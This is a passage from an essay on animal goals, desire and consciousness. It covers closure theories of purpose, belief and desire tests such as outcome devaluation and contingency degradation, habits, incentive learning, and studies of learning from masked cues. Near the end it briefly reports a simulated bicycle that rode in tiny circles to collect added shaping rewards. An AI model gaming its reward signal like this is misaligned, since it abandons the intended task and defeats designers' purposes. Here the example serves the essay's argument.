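A defender of this view can answer that a bacterium falls apart without food whatever anybody thinks, so its needs don't depend on an observer the way goals invented for a stone do. The view therefore has the advantage of picking out one set of conditions from all those an organism might reach.

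To say that meeting those conditions is good for the bacterium is a further step. García-Valdecasas points out that a heart is necessary both for circulating blood and for having a heart attack, but only the first is its function. A supporter of closure could reply that circulation helps maintain the heart and a heart attack does not. But that reply makes self-maintenance the standard, and a flame's heat also helps maintain the flame. *Living systems* notes that we do not say a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve itself. García-Valdecasas thinks a theory of purpose has to include benefit from the start. That may be right, but then closure has not explained where benefit comes from.

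Closure therefore gives good support to the claim that a bacterium needs sugar, but much less to the claim that it wants sugar or that starving matters to it the way it does to a person.

### Dying for offspring or a cause

Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, and a person on hunger strike may starve to death for a political cause. Both are counterexamples to the claim that all of an organism's goals serve its own survival. Jaeger replies that animals that sacrifice themselves usually do so to benefit offspring or other relatives. Human suicide is an exception, but Jaeger notes that it requires overcoming a strong instinct.

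The reply about relatives explains how self-sacrifice could evolve, but it changes the criterion. Spawning does nothing to maintain the salmon's own body. If we say instead that it maintains a form of organisation that parents pass on to their young, the goal would seem to belong to the family line rather than to the fish.

Barandiaran and Rama's web of habits suggests a different reply to the hunger striker example. Her convictions may be part of an identity that she would betray by eating, so she preserves that identity by starving, even though this harms her body. But death ends the identity too. And if both eating and starving can count as maintaining herself, the theory fits whatever she does.

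It would be better to give up the claim that every goal serves survival. Self-maintenance could be necessary for having goals without determining what they are, just as people must be alive to write a will, though the will is about what happens after they die. This view fits both the salmon and the striker, but it weakens the original argument. The strike matters to the striker because she wants what it might achieve, even though she must end it to survive. If wanting is enough to make success matter to her, we need some further reason to deny that success could matter to a being that had wants but did not maintain itself.

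### Where the break falls

Supporters of closure disagree about how sharp the boundary is. García-Valdecasas reports that Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio see a qualitative change that goes "hand in hand" with a quantitative increase in complexity. A dissipative structure maintains itself through a single pattern, while in a cell many constraints maintain one another. Mossio and Bich consider the status of simpler dissipative systems controversial. They also allow that ecosystems might achieve closure, which would mean that a lake could have purposes. Many people would take that as a reason to doubt closure as a criterion.

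There were probably intermediate systems too. Shirt-Ediss (2016), in *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells*, rules out the sudden appearance of a complete cell and studies simple compartments that could have come first. The earliest might have contained chemical reactions but been unable to make their own membranes, and later ones would have made their own. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* treats closure of constraints as a special case of the process loops also found in flames, because constraints themselves change over long enough periods.

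None of this rules out a difference in kind. To explain why a bacterium has a membrane today, we have to mention what its membrane was doing yesterday, which isn't true of a wick or a thermostat's switch. But this explains why the parts exist and adds little to explaining what the bacterium does with them. A battery-powered robot that tumbled less often when sugar was rising would climb the gradient in the same way and for the same immediate reason.

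*Life as Plasmas* (2026) places the transition at the step "from a flame to a cell", the only point where closure could mark a break. Bacteria, oak trees, rats and people are all on the cell side. The cells in a rat's liver maintain their membranes much as a bacterium does, so closure cannot distinguish an animal that wants food, or feels hungry, from an organism that only needs food.

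## Testing whether action depends on belief and desire

A bacterium needs sugar and swims towards it. A rat that runs to a food dish needs food too, but it may run because it wants the food and expects running to get it to the dish. We can't tell whether this is why it runs just by watching it. An experimenter can test this by changing what running achieves, or how much the rat likes the food, and seeing whether it still runs.

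The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this idea into two criteria in 1990 and restated them in reply to critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). An animal's action warrants an intentional explanation only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief that it causes some outcome and on a desire for that outcome. The belief and desire must also combine rationally, as when a woman who wants bread takes a street because she believes it leads to a bakery.

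Behaviour can be useful to an animal without meeting either criterion. Ants carry their dead out of the nest, which keeps it clean, but Chappell (2005), in *What Behaviour is About*, points out that they are only responding to oleic acid, a chemical that forms as a corpse decays. They also carry out a live nest-mate daubed with the acid, however much it struggles. Heyes and Dickinson argue that because natural selection has fitted animals to their usual surroundings, behaviour that involves no beliefs will often look rational in those surroundings. To detect beliefs, experimenters need situations in which actions don't have their usual effects.

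### Changing what an action does

In contingency degradation, an animal first learns that an action, such as pressing a lever, brings food. The experimenter then starts to give it the same food when it hasn't pressed. A simple measure of how much difference the action makes is

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of a pellet in any second when it presses and no chance otherwise, so ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter adds a 10% chance in every second when it doesn't press, ΔP falls to zero. Food still follows pressing as often as before, so a rat that merely connected pressing with something good would have little reason to slow down, but a rat that pressed because it believed pressing produced pellets should press less. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals typically do press less.

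Free food might also slow a rat down by making it less hungry. *Controlling one's world* describes a way to check this with marmosets that learned two actions, each earning a different juice. The researchers looked for a bigger drop in responding when the free juice was the one the marmoset was working for. An animal that had drunk enough should slow down whichever juice was free.

An omission schedule reverses the usual relation between action and reward by giving the animal food only if it does not make the response. If withholding the response always brings food, ΔP is −1. An animal that responds because it believes the response brings food should learn to stop.

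### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put real chicks in much the same position as Kenton's imaginary mouse in the rearranged corridor. Forty hungry chicks, a few days old, had learned to eat from a cup in a narrow alley. Photocells then tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction the chick walked.

For half the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If a chick standing 10 centimetres from the cup took a 1-centimetre step towards it, the cup moved 2 centimetres away and the gap grew to 11. A 1-centimetre step away shrank the gap to 9, so the chick could reach the food only by walking 10 centimetres away from it. For the control chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they just had to walk further than usual. In two of the four groups, everything the chick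 could see moved along with the cup.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time. On the last day, it had ten more trials with the cup standing still.

| What moved | Distance compared with the chick | Success while it moved | Success with the cup still |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All visible surroundings | Twice as far | 22% | 97% |
| All visible surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 96% |
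| Cup only | Twice as far | 35% | 100% |
| Cup only | Half as far | 99% | 100% |

The chicks that had to walk away succeeded on just under 30% of trials on average. They had almost no trouble once the cup stood still, so neither a lack of hunger nor an inability to walk explains their failures.

Hershberger explains the failure with Powers's theory of control. A chick normally steers by negative feedback, because each step towards the cup makes the cup look bigger. The apparatus turned this into positive feedback, so each correction increased the error, as happens when a heating thermostat is wired to an air conditioner. A system that could reorganise itself would eventually reverse its response, but most of these chicks did not do so in 100 trials.

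Some chicks learned more than the averages show. When only the cup moved, all but one of the chicks that had to walk away from the cup succeeded at some point on four trials in a row from the furthest starting position. They had learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked where they and the cup would meet. Later they began to turn towards the cup too early, which drove it away, and they did worse.

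One chick in the harder group, where all the surroundings moved, succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stepped sideways with its head up, looking at the tape above the cup, and lowered its head to eat when the tape was directly in front of it. If it looked down too soon, it chased the cup like the others. This chick had evidently learned a movement that led to food, but could use it only while it wasn't looking at the cup.

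*Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* interprets the experiment as a conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental learning. In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, as when Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food. In instrumental learning, it learns what its own actions cause. The sight of food draws a chick forward regardless of what it has learned about the effects of walking, so the chick has to overcome this pull to succeed.

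### Pigeons that pecked away their grain

Pigeons make a similar mistake with a disc that lights up before grain arrives. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins in which the grain came regardless of what the birds did. Still, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the disc within 160 trials, and most of them first pecked it between trials 20 and 40.

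Pigeons also peck the disc when doing so makes them miss food. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* describes an experiment in which Hearst and Jenkins put the disc at one end of a long box and the grain at the other. The pigeons crossed the box to peck the lit disc, and kept doing so even when the grain was available so briefly that they missed it.

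On an omission schedule, grain follows a light unless the pigeon pecks. Heyes and Dickinson show the record of one pigeon over 40 trials. At first it pecked at a high rate because the light had always signalled grain. Its pecks cancelled the grain, so the light stopped being a signal and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, grain followed the light again and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely.

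### What the failures show

Philosopher Colin Allen and biologist Marc Bekoff objected to Heyes and Dickinson's conclusions from such experiments. They suggested that a chick that reaches food on 30% of trials might sensibly keep believing that approaching food gets it there. People similarly keep phoning an office that answers one call in three.

Heyes and Dickinson reply that this doesn't explain the cycles. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought grain, the grain that arrived when it held back should have weakened that belief. Instead, the grain brought the pecking back. This is a good answer for the pigeon, whose pecks never produced grain on the omission schedule, but it is less conclusive for the chicks, which sometimes snatched a beakful of food as the cup receded.

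The cycles show that the pecking doesn't depend on a belief that pecking brings grain, but pigeons may still have beliefs about what their actions do. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared trials with a red disc, where pecking cancelled the grain, with trials with a white disc, where pecking made no difference. The pigeons were sensitive to the omission rule, though it didn't stop them pecking. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, which models this behaviour as an interaction between the two kinds of learning, notes that many people also find it hard to learn to earn a reward by not acting. Those people have beliefs, so failing an omission test doesn't prove that an animal has none.

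Allen and Bekoff also objected that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. An animal may fail to change its behaviour because it lacks the belief being tested, or because the experimenter is wrong about its other beliefs and desires. Heyes and Dickinson accept this, but they worry that people who can always explain away a failed test will never give up intentional explanations, even for sunflowers that turn towards the sun or mimosa leaves that react to touch. Someone who thinks that attributing beliefs to animals states a fact about them should be able to say what evidence would count against it.

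Finally, Allen and Bekoff argued that beliefs may affect an animal other than through practical reasoning. For instance, a predator's mental image of its prey might be about that prey even if none of the predator's actions pass the tests. Heyes and Dickinson replied that we could never tell such an image from a state that isn't about anything, unless the image can control behaviour that makes sense given what it represents.

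Colin Allen (2001), in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial*, suggests looking for another kind of evidence, whether a system can tell when its own representations are wrong. A thermostat can't, because it responds to someone bending its metal coil by hand as it would to a change in temperature. Allen contrasts this with an anecdote about vervet monkeys. Low-ranking males treated an infant less aggressively when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when she was behind a one-way mirror. The mothers later attacked males they had seen misbehave. After a few such experiences, males that found a one-way mirror in their cage paid more attention to it than to the infant. Allen takes this to suggest that they could distinguish seeming to be unwatched from being unwatched. A better controlled experiment would have to rule out that they had simply come to fear mirrors.

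Chappell imagines a similar test for ants. If they grew suspicious of oleic acid after dragging out live nest-mates, and began to check for other signs of death, we would have some reason to think they had a concept of death. Chappell adds that a belief should be available for many purposes, whereas an ant's detection of the acid leads only to removal. According to Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*, a 2020 article by Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak lists four criteria for animal belief, the first of which is flexible use of information.

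### Changing what an outcome is worth

The standard test for desire is outcome devaluation, which Adams and Dickinson used with rats in 1981. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains the usual design. Rats first learn to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with the lever removed, the experimenter gives some of them pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride. The injection makes them sick, and they come to reject the pellets. Other rats get the same pellets and injections on separate days, so they don't connect the two. Finally, all the rats can press the lever again, but it no longer produces anything.

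The rats that now dislike the pellets press less. They have never been sick after pressing, so they can't have learned directly that pressing is bad. They must combine what they learned about the lever with what they later learned about the pellets. *Investigating habits* describes this result in an early experiment by Adams, for rats whose training stopped soon after they mastered the task.

The final test has to take place without pellets because a much simpler learner could pass if they still came. Suppose a rat stores only one number, V, for how good it is to press the lever. After each press, V moves a tenth of the way towards the value of whatever followed. If V starts at 1, then after ten presses that produce nothing it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, whether or not the rat likes pellets, so the two groups would press equally often. But if each press still produced a pellet, V would stay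 at 1 for rats that liked pellets and fall to about 0.35 for rats that now found them worthless. The groups would then differ even though neither had any memory of what the lever produced. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) gives this possibility of new learning as the reason for leaving rewards out.

A version of the experiment with two rewards rules out the possibility that the rats are just ill or full. A rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution, and then eats as many pellets as it wants. If the rat is merely less hungry, it should do less of both, but if it remembers which action brings which food, it should mostly cut back on the lever.

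A rat that passes the devaluation test therefore has both information about what an action leads to and a current value for the outcome. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action as the integration of these two. But the test is weak evidence that the rat takes pressing to *cause* the pellets. The lever might simply remind it of pellets, and the unpleasant memory might put it off. Contingency degradation helps separate these possibilities, and *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes running both tests on the same animals.

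### Actions and habits

Some rats fail the devaluation test and keep pressing for a pellet they would refuse to eat. Psychologists call this a habit and explain it as a learned link between a situation and a response, in which the outcome plays no part. A person acts from habit in much the same way if she sets off for the bakery when she already has plenty of bread.

Bouton's laboratory found that long training does not reliably turn actions into habits, although the usual account is that practice does so. In these experiments by Thrailkill and colleagues, rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone. The researchers trained them for 4, 22 or 66 sessions before making the pellets unpleasant. Even the rats trained longest, with about 1,054 rewarded presses, pressed less after this devaluation. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to form a habit in the standard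 method, in which rats can press for a long time without any signal.

The reward schedule mattered more than the amount of practice. In the original procedure, rats earned a pellet during only about half of the tones. The researchers compared this with a schedule in which rats earned at least one pellet during every tone, keeping the total number of rewarded presses the same. Rats on the new schedule formed a habit, while rats on the original schedule remained sensitive to the value of the pellets. The researchers got the same result with 6-second tones. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits on both schedules.

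Bouton argues that habits form because animals pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. An unexpected reward or a move to a different place can make habitual behaviour sensitive to its outcome again, which suggests that the rat still knew what the lever produced.

These results make it misleading to ask simply whether rats act on desires. A rat may press a lever because it wants a pellet, then a month later press the same lever with the same movement out of habit. An intentional goal claim can therefore be true of one of an animal's actions and false of another. Nor does a single habit show that an animal lacks desires, since people have many habits and many desires.

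### Why thirsty rats have to taste first

A rat's desires don't directly follow its bodily needs. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes experiments in which hungry rats learned two actions, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead. Sugar solution is much more useful to a thirsty rat than dry pellets, but the rats worked more for it only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

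Rats that learned to press a lever for food while hungry don't immediately press less when they are no longer hungry, and rats that learned while well fed don't immediately press more when they become hungry. Their pressing changes only after they have eaten the food in their new state. Psychologists call this incentive learning, because the animal learns what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by experiencing it in that state.

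The proportional thermostat described earlier adds 1,500 watts as soon as the room cools by one degree, without having to learn the value of warmth. Pavlovian responses are more like the thermostat's. For example, a signal that rats learned to associate with a salty drink while thirsty can spur them on later when their bodies lack salt. Burton and Balleine say that changes in need also affect habits directly. A little surprisingly, the behaviour with the best claim to depend on desire is the slowest to respond to need. But the delay shows that the rat's action depends on a stored value for sugar solution that thirst alone doesn't change.

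Heyes and Dickinson use the same finding as a warning. An experimenter might make rats thirsty, see no change in how hard they work for sugar solution, and conclude that their behaviour doesn't depend on desire. That conclusion would be wrong, because the experimenter would have changed the rats' need for the drink without changing their desire for it.

Adults rarely notice this gap between need and action in themselves, perhaps because they have drunk water when thirsty thousands of times. It is easier to see in young rats. Burton and Balleine cite work by Changizi and colleagues, who found that rat pups deprived of food did not look for it unless they had eaten while hungry before. Burton and Balleine attribute the effect of tasting food to an emotional response to it, which raises the separate question of whether felt pleasure connects need to action.

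People can also revise a value because of what somebody tells them. *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning in a proportion of individuals* describes a task in which participants use a joystick to tilt a vending machine left or right and learn which outcome each tilt brings. The experimenter then tells them that one outcome is now worth fewer credits, and they choose again without seeing any results. People whose goal-directed action is intact favour the other direction, although some people with psychosis don't. The task isn't an exact match for the rat experiments, because learning that something is worth fewer credits differs from losing one's appetite for it. But it does show that people can change what they do because of something they are told, without tasting anything.

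### Evidence from brains

Brain research suggests that the distinction between action and habit is more than a description of behaviour. Bouton summarises research showing that as rats form a habit, control of behaviour moves from the inner to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain. Different areas of the prefrontal cortex are also involved at each stage. Burton and Balleine describe a network, including the amygdala, insular cortex and orbitofrontal cortex, that encodes the value of outcomes. It connects to another network, centred on the striatum, that encodes which actions lead to which outcomes.

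Brain damage can also cause people to act in ways that don't match what they want. Manohar and Akam discuss a study by Reber and colleagues of six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain near the midline. The patients learned to press one key for a sweet food and another for a savoury one. They then ate as much of one food as they could. Afterwards they could press the keys again, knowing that they would eat whatever they earned.

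Healthy people, and patients with damage elsewhere, pressed less for the food they were full of. The six patients also rated that food as less desirable, but they kept choosing it as often as before. They seem to have known what they wanted but been unable to use that knowledge to choose a key. If this is right, an intentional action requires a belief, a desire and a way to combine them.

An important weakness of this study is that the machines still dispensed capsules of food during the final test. Healthy participants might have learned to press less by seeing capsules they no longer wanted, and the patients might just have been slow to change any response. Manohar and Akam suggest telling participants that the food will come after the test, which would make the test much more like the version for rats. They also suggest checking whether the patients change their behaviour when a key stops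 working.

### Fruit flies

The ants' response to oleic acid is one behaviour in one kind of insect, and other insects learn from rewards. Seidenbecher, Sanders and colleagues (2020), in *Reward foraging task and model-based analysis reveal how fruit flies learn value*, studied hungry fruit flies in tracks 5 centimetres long. The flies were genetically modified so that red light activated their sugar-sensing neurons. When a fly walked into a zone at one end of its track, a brief flash sometimes gave it the sensation of sweetness. Flies tended to spend more time at that end when the flash was more likely.

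The researchers compared several mathematical models of the flies' choices. The flies behaved as though they stored a value, Q, for returning to the zone. In the models, each return changes this value to

Q + α(R − Q)

where R is the reward and α is the learning rate. In the models that fitted best, Q also shrank when the fly did not return, as if the fly were forgetting. This is the same kind of rule as the one for V in the example of the lever. It contains a value for going back but nothing that represents sweetness, so a fly that worked this way would fail a devaluation test.

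It does not follow that flies work this way. A rat's behaviour during ordinary lever training might fit such a model well, and only changing the value of the pellets would reveal that the rat knew more. To test flies, an experimenter would have to make the sweet sensation less attractive after training, then switch off the light and see whether the flies still returned to the zone.

### A machine that would pass

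Engineers could build a simple machine to pass all these tests. It would need to keep two records. One would be an estimate of ΔP for each action and outcome, which is how much more likely the outcome is when the machine takes the action. The other would be v, how good each outcome was when the machine last consumed it. The machine would give each action the score

score = sum over outcomes of ΔP × v

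and take the action with the highest score, or do nothing if no score was above zero.

Suppose that pressing a lever brings pellets with a ΔP of 0.1 and pulling a chain brings sugar solution with the same ΔP. If pellets are worth 1 and sugar solution 0.8, the scores are 0.1 and 0.08, so the machine presses the lever. If a bad experience with pellets then changes their value to −1, the lever's score becomes −0.1 and the machine switches to the chain without pressing the lever again. If pellets instead start to arrive just as often without a press, ΔP drops to zero and the machine also stops pressing. On an omission schedule it would learn not to respond, so it would do better on this test than the pigeons. It would also show incentive learning, because a change in its needs wouldn't alter v until it consumed the outcome again.

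This is only a few lines of code, and researchers have built far more detailed models. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a computer model of the brain systems involved. In the model, the sight of a lever activates a representation of the food, which biases the choice of action. The activation is stronger when the simulated animal is hungry than when it is full.

Such a simple machine would pass the tests because it keeps a record of what its actions do and a separate record of what the results are worth, which is what the tests are designed to detect. Its passing is therefore no reason to think the tests worthless. The internal organisation they require is not complicated, but most simple machines lack it. A thermostat made a thousand times more sensitive would still not change its behaviour in response to new information about the outcome alone, and neither would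 the learner that stores only V, even after years of practice.

It is harder to say whether this organisation amounts to wanting. The machine's belief about pellets would be very thin, since it might recognise them by a single signal, as ants recognise corpses, and could use the information only to choose between a lever and a chain. More sensors and more uses for the information would gradually remove that objection. They would not satisfy Bedau, who would ask whether pellets benefited the machine, or a supporter of closure, who would point out that the machine would last just as long without pellets.

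But neither objection gives us a reason to deny that the machine represents pellets, values them or presses the lever because of what pressing does. Making an intentional goal claim means attributing all three to a system, and the machine would have at least a rudimentary form of each. Anyone who accepts a rat's test results as evidence that it wants food should either accept the same conclusion about the machine or say what else wanting requires. If the answer is that the rat feels hungry and the machine doesn't, these tests can't confirm that difference, because nothing in the machine's design depends on feeling anything.

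## Testing what conscious experience adds

A hungry rat that presses a lever for pellets may feel its hunger. A machine that kept separate records of what its actions do and what the results are worth would press the lever for much the same reasons, but hardly anyone thinks it would feel anything. To learn what the feeling contributes, an experimenter has to change what someone experiences and keep everything else the same. This is difficult with people and harder with animals, which can't tell us what they feel.

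Wanting and feeling seem to come apart in both directions. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, describe an experiment in which people who had once been addicted to opioids pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they reported feeling nothing. They worked for a reward without experiencing it. People with pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, can feel where an injury is but do not mind it. According to Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, such patients show no distress and do not ask for the painful treatment to stop. They have at least part of an experience that normally makes people want relief, without wanting it. Neither case is clean. The morphine may have had an effect too faint to put into words, and the brain damage may have changed the experience as well as the response to it. (Searle's view allows for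 wants that nobody feels, as long as they could become conscious.)

### Why experience has to make a difference

Suppose an animal guards an injured leg and we want to know whether it is in pain. Bayes' rule gives

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(guarding | pain)/P(guarding | no pain).

Behaviour is evidence of experience only if it is more likely when there is experience. Suppose we think an animal is as likely to feel pain as not, and then we see it guard an injured leg. If guarding is four times as likely in an animal that feels pain, the odds that it feels pain rise to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. If an animal without feelings would guard its leg just as often, the odds stay even.

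The simplest reason a behaviour might be more likely in a conscious system is that experience helps to cause it. The biologist Thomas Huxley thought experience has no such effect, and in 1874 he compared consciousness to a steam engine's whistle, which does nothing to turn the wheels. Even if he was right, behaviour could be indirect evidence of experience, because the same physical process could cause both. But to make that inference we would first need to know which systems are conscious, and each of us has only observed our own experience. Other people's reports would not help, since on Huxley's view their feelings do not cause what they say. Experiments could not reveal which behaviour needs experience either, because on his view no behaviour needs it.

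Most researchers therefore start by assuming that experience has some function. They look for something people can do only when they are aware, then check whether animals can do it too.

### Three accounts of what feeling is for

Dickinson and Balleine's answer, the hedonic interface theory, grew out of their work on incentive learning. Paul and Mendl (2018), in *Animal emotion*, explain that the theory starts from a difference between two systems: the Pavlovian system responds to bodily need at once, while the goal-directed system must wait until the animal tastes the food or drink. Dickinson and Balleine propose that conscious pleasure and disgust connect the two. In their theory, when a thirsty rat drinks sugar solution, its thirst makes the drink pleasant, and the goal-directed system uses that pleasure to set the drink's value.

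This would explain why the rat has to taste the drink first, but not why the signal between the two systems has to be felt. The machine with two records would also update an outcome's value only when it consumed the outcome. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, gives a more detailed mechanism with a similar function. The benefit of food arrives long after the animal has eaten it, so it is hard for the animal to learn which action led to the benefit. Dayan suggests that taste supplies an early estimate, which the gut can later correct.

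In one of Dayan's simulations, a place offers food 30% of the time, and digestion reveals ten steps later that the food is worth 1. The place should therefore end up with a value of 0.3. At each step, the program changes the value of the current state by a tenth of

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward at that step, V is the value learned so far and φ is the estimate from taste. Without φ, news of the reward moves back by only one step per meal, so the value of the place does not change until the eleventh meal. If taste sets φ to 1 as soon as the food is in the mouth, the place gains 0.1 at the first meal. No term in the equation stands for a feeling. It remains possible that pleasure *is* this kind of signal when a brain produces it, but the usefulness of the signal doesn't show that it must be felt.

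Ginsburg and Jablonka link experience to a wider ability, unlimited associative learning. An animal with this ability can learn about compounds, which are combinations of features or movements that matter only as a whole. For example, it might learn that a blue light with a high tone means food, although neither means food alone. It can also build on what it has learned to learn more. According to Moncoucy and colleagues, Jablonka and Ginsburg think this requires an animal to tell complex stimuli apart, combine information over time, hold it in working memory, evaluate and re-evaluate it, and use it to direct attention. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that a lineage with all of these capacities has become sentient, so the ability is a sign of experience more than a single function of it.

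*The value of consciousness* itself offers a third account. No organism can measure its own evolutionary fitness, so some evolved feelings that roughly track it. Hunger is unpleasant because going without food tends to be harmful. Feelings also let an animal compare very different things, as when a rat puts up with cold to reach tastier food. Moncoucy and colleagues suggest that an animal must feel a reward to make full use of it in guiding complex behaviour that extends over time.

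The three accounts disagree about simple instrumental learning. Suppose a woman learns to press a button whenever she sees a square, because pressing then wins her money. Ginsburg and Jablonka do not count this as a sign of experience, since it involves one feature and one movement. Moncoucy and colleagues think it does depend on experience, at least in humans. They say that in Dickinson and Balleine's hedonic interface theory, no form of instrumental learning is a function of consciousness. This seems to conflict with the theory's claim that experience plays a part in goal-directed action, which is one kind of instrumental behaviour. Both can be true if the theory requires experience for learning how good the money is, but not for learning that pressing the button brings it. Dickinson and Balleine also hold that the stored value, once learned, contains no feeling, but Moncoucy and colleagues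 are unsure about this.

Moncoucy and colleagues concede that an unconscious system could in principle produce signals of value. Their main reason for thinking experience isn't a mere by-product is that people pursue experiences for their own sake. Sweetness once indicated useful calories, but people now seek it even when it harms them, and they jump off cliffs with parachutes for the thrill. This shows that an internal signal can become a goal, but it is weaker evidence that the signal must be felt, because programs without any apparent feelings also pursue signals for their own sake. Dayan mentions a simulated bicycle whose designers added extra rewards to help it learn. It learned to ride in tiny circles, pursuing those rewards at the expense of what they were meant to teach it.

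### Learning from symbols nobody sees

Moncoucy and colleagues rely on experiments that test whether people can learn which action is rewarded when they do not consciously see the cue. *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) reports an experiment in which 38 volunteers saw one of two symbols on each trial and decided whether to press the space bar. Pressing won a token for one symbol and lost a token for the other, and not pressing had the opposite result. In one condition the symbols were clearly visible. In the other, visual noise appeared before and after each symbol, and the researchers shortened the display until each volunteer said they were only guessing whether the symbol was symmetrical.

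The researchers measured learning with d′, which compares how often people press for the winning symbol with how often they press for the losing one. It is zero if they press equally often for both. In 70 trials with visible symbols, the average was 2.90, the score of someone who presses for about 93% of winning symbols and 7% of losing ones. With masked symbols, it was 0.03. The masked-symbol data were about 17 times more likely if people had learned nothing than if they had learned as much as the researchers expected from earlier work with visible cues.

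People also failed to use what they already knew. They first learned about a pair of symbols in plain view, and the researchers then masked the same pair for another 70 trials. The average d′ fell to −0.26, which was not reliably different from zero. People still tended to repeat what they had done on the previous trial if it had won a token, so they had not given up.

The first result in this field suggested instead that people can learn from cues they don't consciously see. In *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (2008), Pessiglione and colleagues showed 20 people masked symbols for 33 or 50 milliseconds and reported that they learned to respond to the ones that predicted money. When asked whether two masked symbols were the same or different, these people were right 48% of the time, no better than chance. The entry of the same title in FORRT's database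 of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Skora and colleagues in 2023, which failed.

Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, had already tried two methods. One was a more sensitive version of the 2008 task. The other replaced money with a reward that is pleasant in itself, and hid the symbols with continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye keep a person from noticing what the other eye is shown. This second method let the symbol, the action and the reward overlap in time. People did not learn with either method. But Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015), in *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, found that people could learn from unseen cues, as long as they were attending to the place where the cue appeared. The evidence now leans against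 unconscious learning of this kind but doesn't settle the question.

Even a settled result would not show that rewards must be felt, because Skora and colleagues tested awareness of cues. They hid the symbol but left the token that rewarded a correct choice in full view. Besides removing awareness, masking also weakens the signal that the symbol sends through the brain. The researchers discarded every trial on which someone identified the symbol's symmetry correctly and with any confidence, 17% of the masked trials. This was a sensible way to exclude awareness, but it also removed the trials on which the symbol was likely to have registered best.

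Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, provide some reason to take the weak signal seriously. They gave people 400 training trials in which each of four symbols led to one of two brands of ice cream. People learned to take the ice creams that won points and skip the others. The researchers then changed which brand was valuable, which made the trained response wrong for half of the symbols. If habit controlled people's responses, they should have done worse on those symbols. After exclusions, 75 people remained.

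| Symbol | Correct response | Correct when visible | Correct when masked |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Still valuable | Take | 86% | 46% |
| Newly valuable | Take | 54% | 44% |
| Still worthless | Pass | 86% | 56% |
| Newly worthless | Pass | 67% | 56% |

With visible symbols, people often slipped into the old response. Masked symbols had almost no effect on their choices, and they took the ice cream on 44% to 46% of trials whichever symbol was shown. The hedonic interface theory gives feeling a role in goal-directed action but not in habit, so it does not predict that habits would fail too. One explanation is that both kinds of behaviour need awareness. Another is that a masked symbol has too little effect on the brain to trigger either. However, Skora and colleagues cite experiments in which similar masked stimuli did support simple associations between a sight and a sound, which is a difficulty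 for the second explanation.

### Working for unnoticed rewards

Experiments with hidden cues have had more success in changing how hard people work, as in the task described near the beginning, where people squeezed a grip for money. In 2012, Ziauddeen and colleagues used food instead, and flashed pictures of the food on offer too quickly for people to see. Mason and Lavery report that people still squeezed harder for food they valued more. After people had eaten their fill of one food, such as pizza, unseen pictures of it affected their effort less.

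This is much like a devaluation test with an unseen cue, and people passed it. The result fits the hedonic interface theory well. Participants had consciously tasted the food while they became full, which would have lowered its stored value, and the theory allows that value to guide action later without any feeling. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a reward must be felt each time it guides what we do. But the experimenters had told participants to squeeze and why, so the hidden pictures affected only the force. In the experiments by Skora and Höhmann, people had to choose whether to act, and they had learned what the symbols meant in one training session, whereas people learn what pizza looks like over a lifetime.

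Some psychologists have made the stronger claim that a cue can give people a goal without their knowing it. Bargh and colleagues reported in 2001 that people who came across words such as "strive" in a puzzle did better on later puzzles, supposedly because the words had given them the goal of doing well. People could see the words but did not realise that the words had influenced them. Harris and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in 2013, with 98 and 66 people, and found no effect in either.

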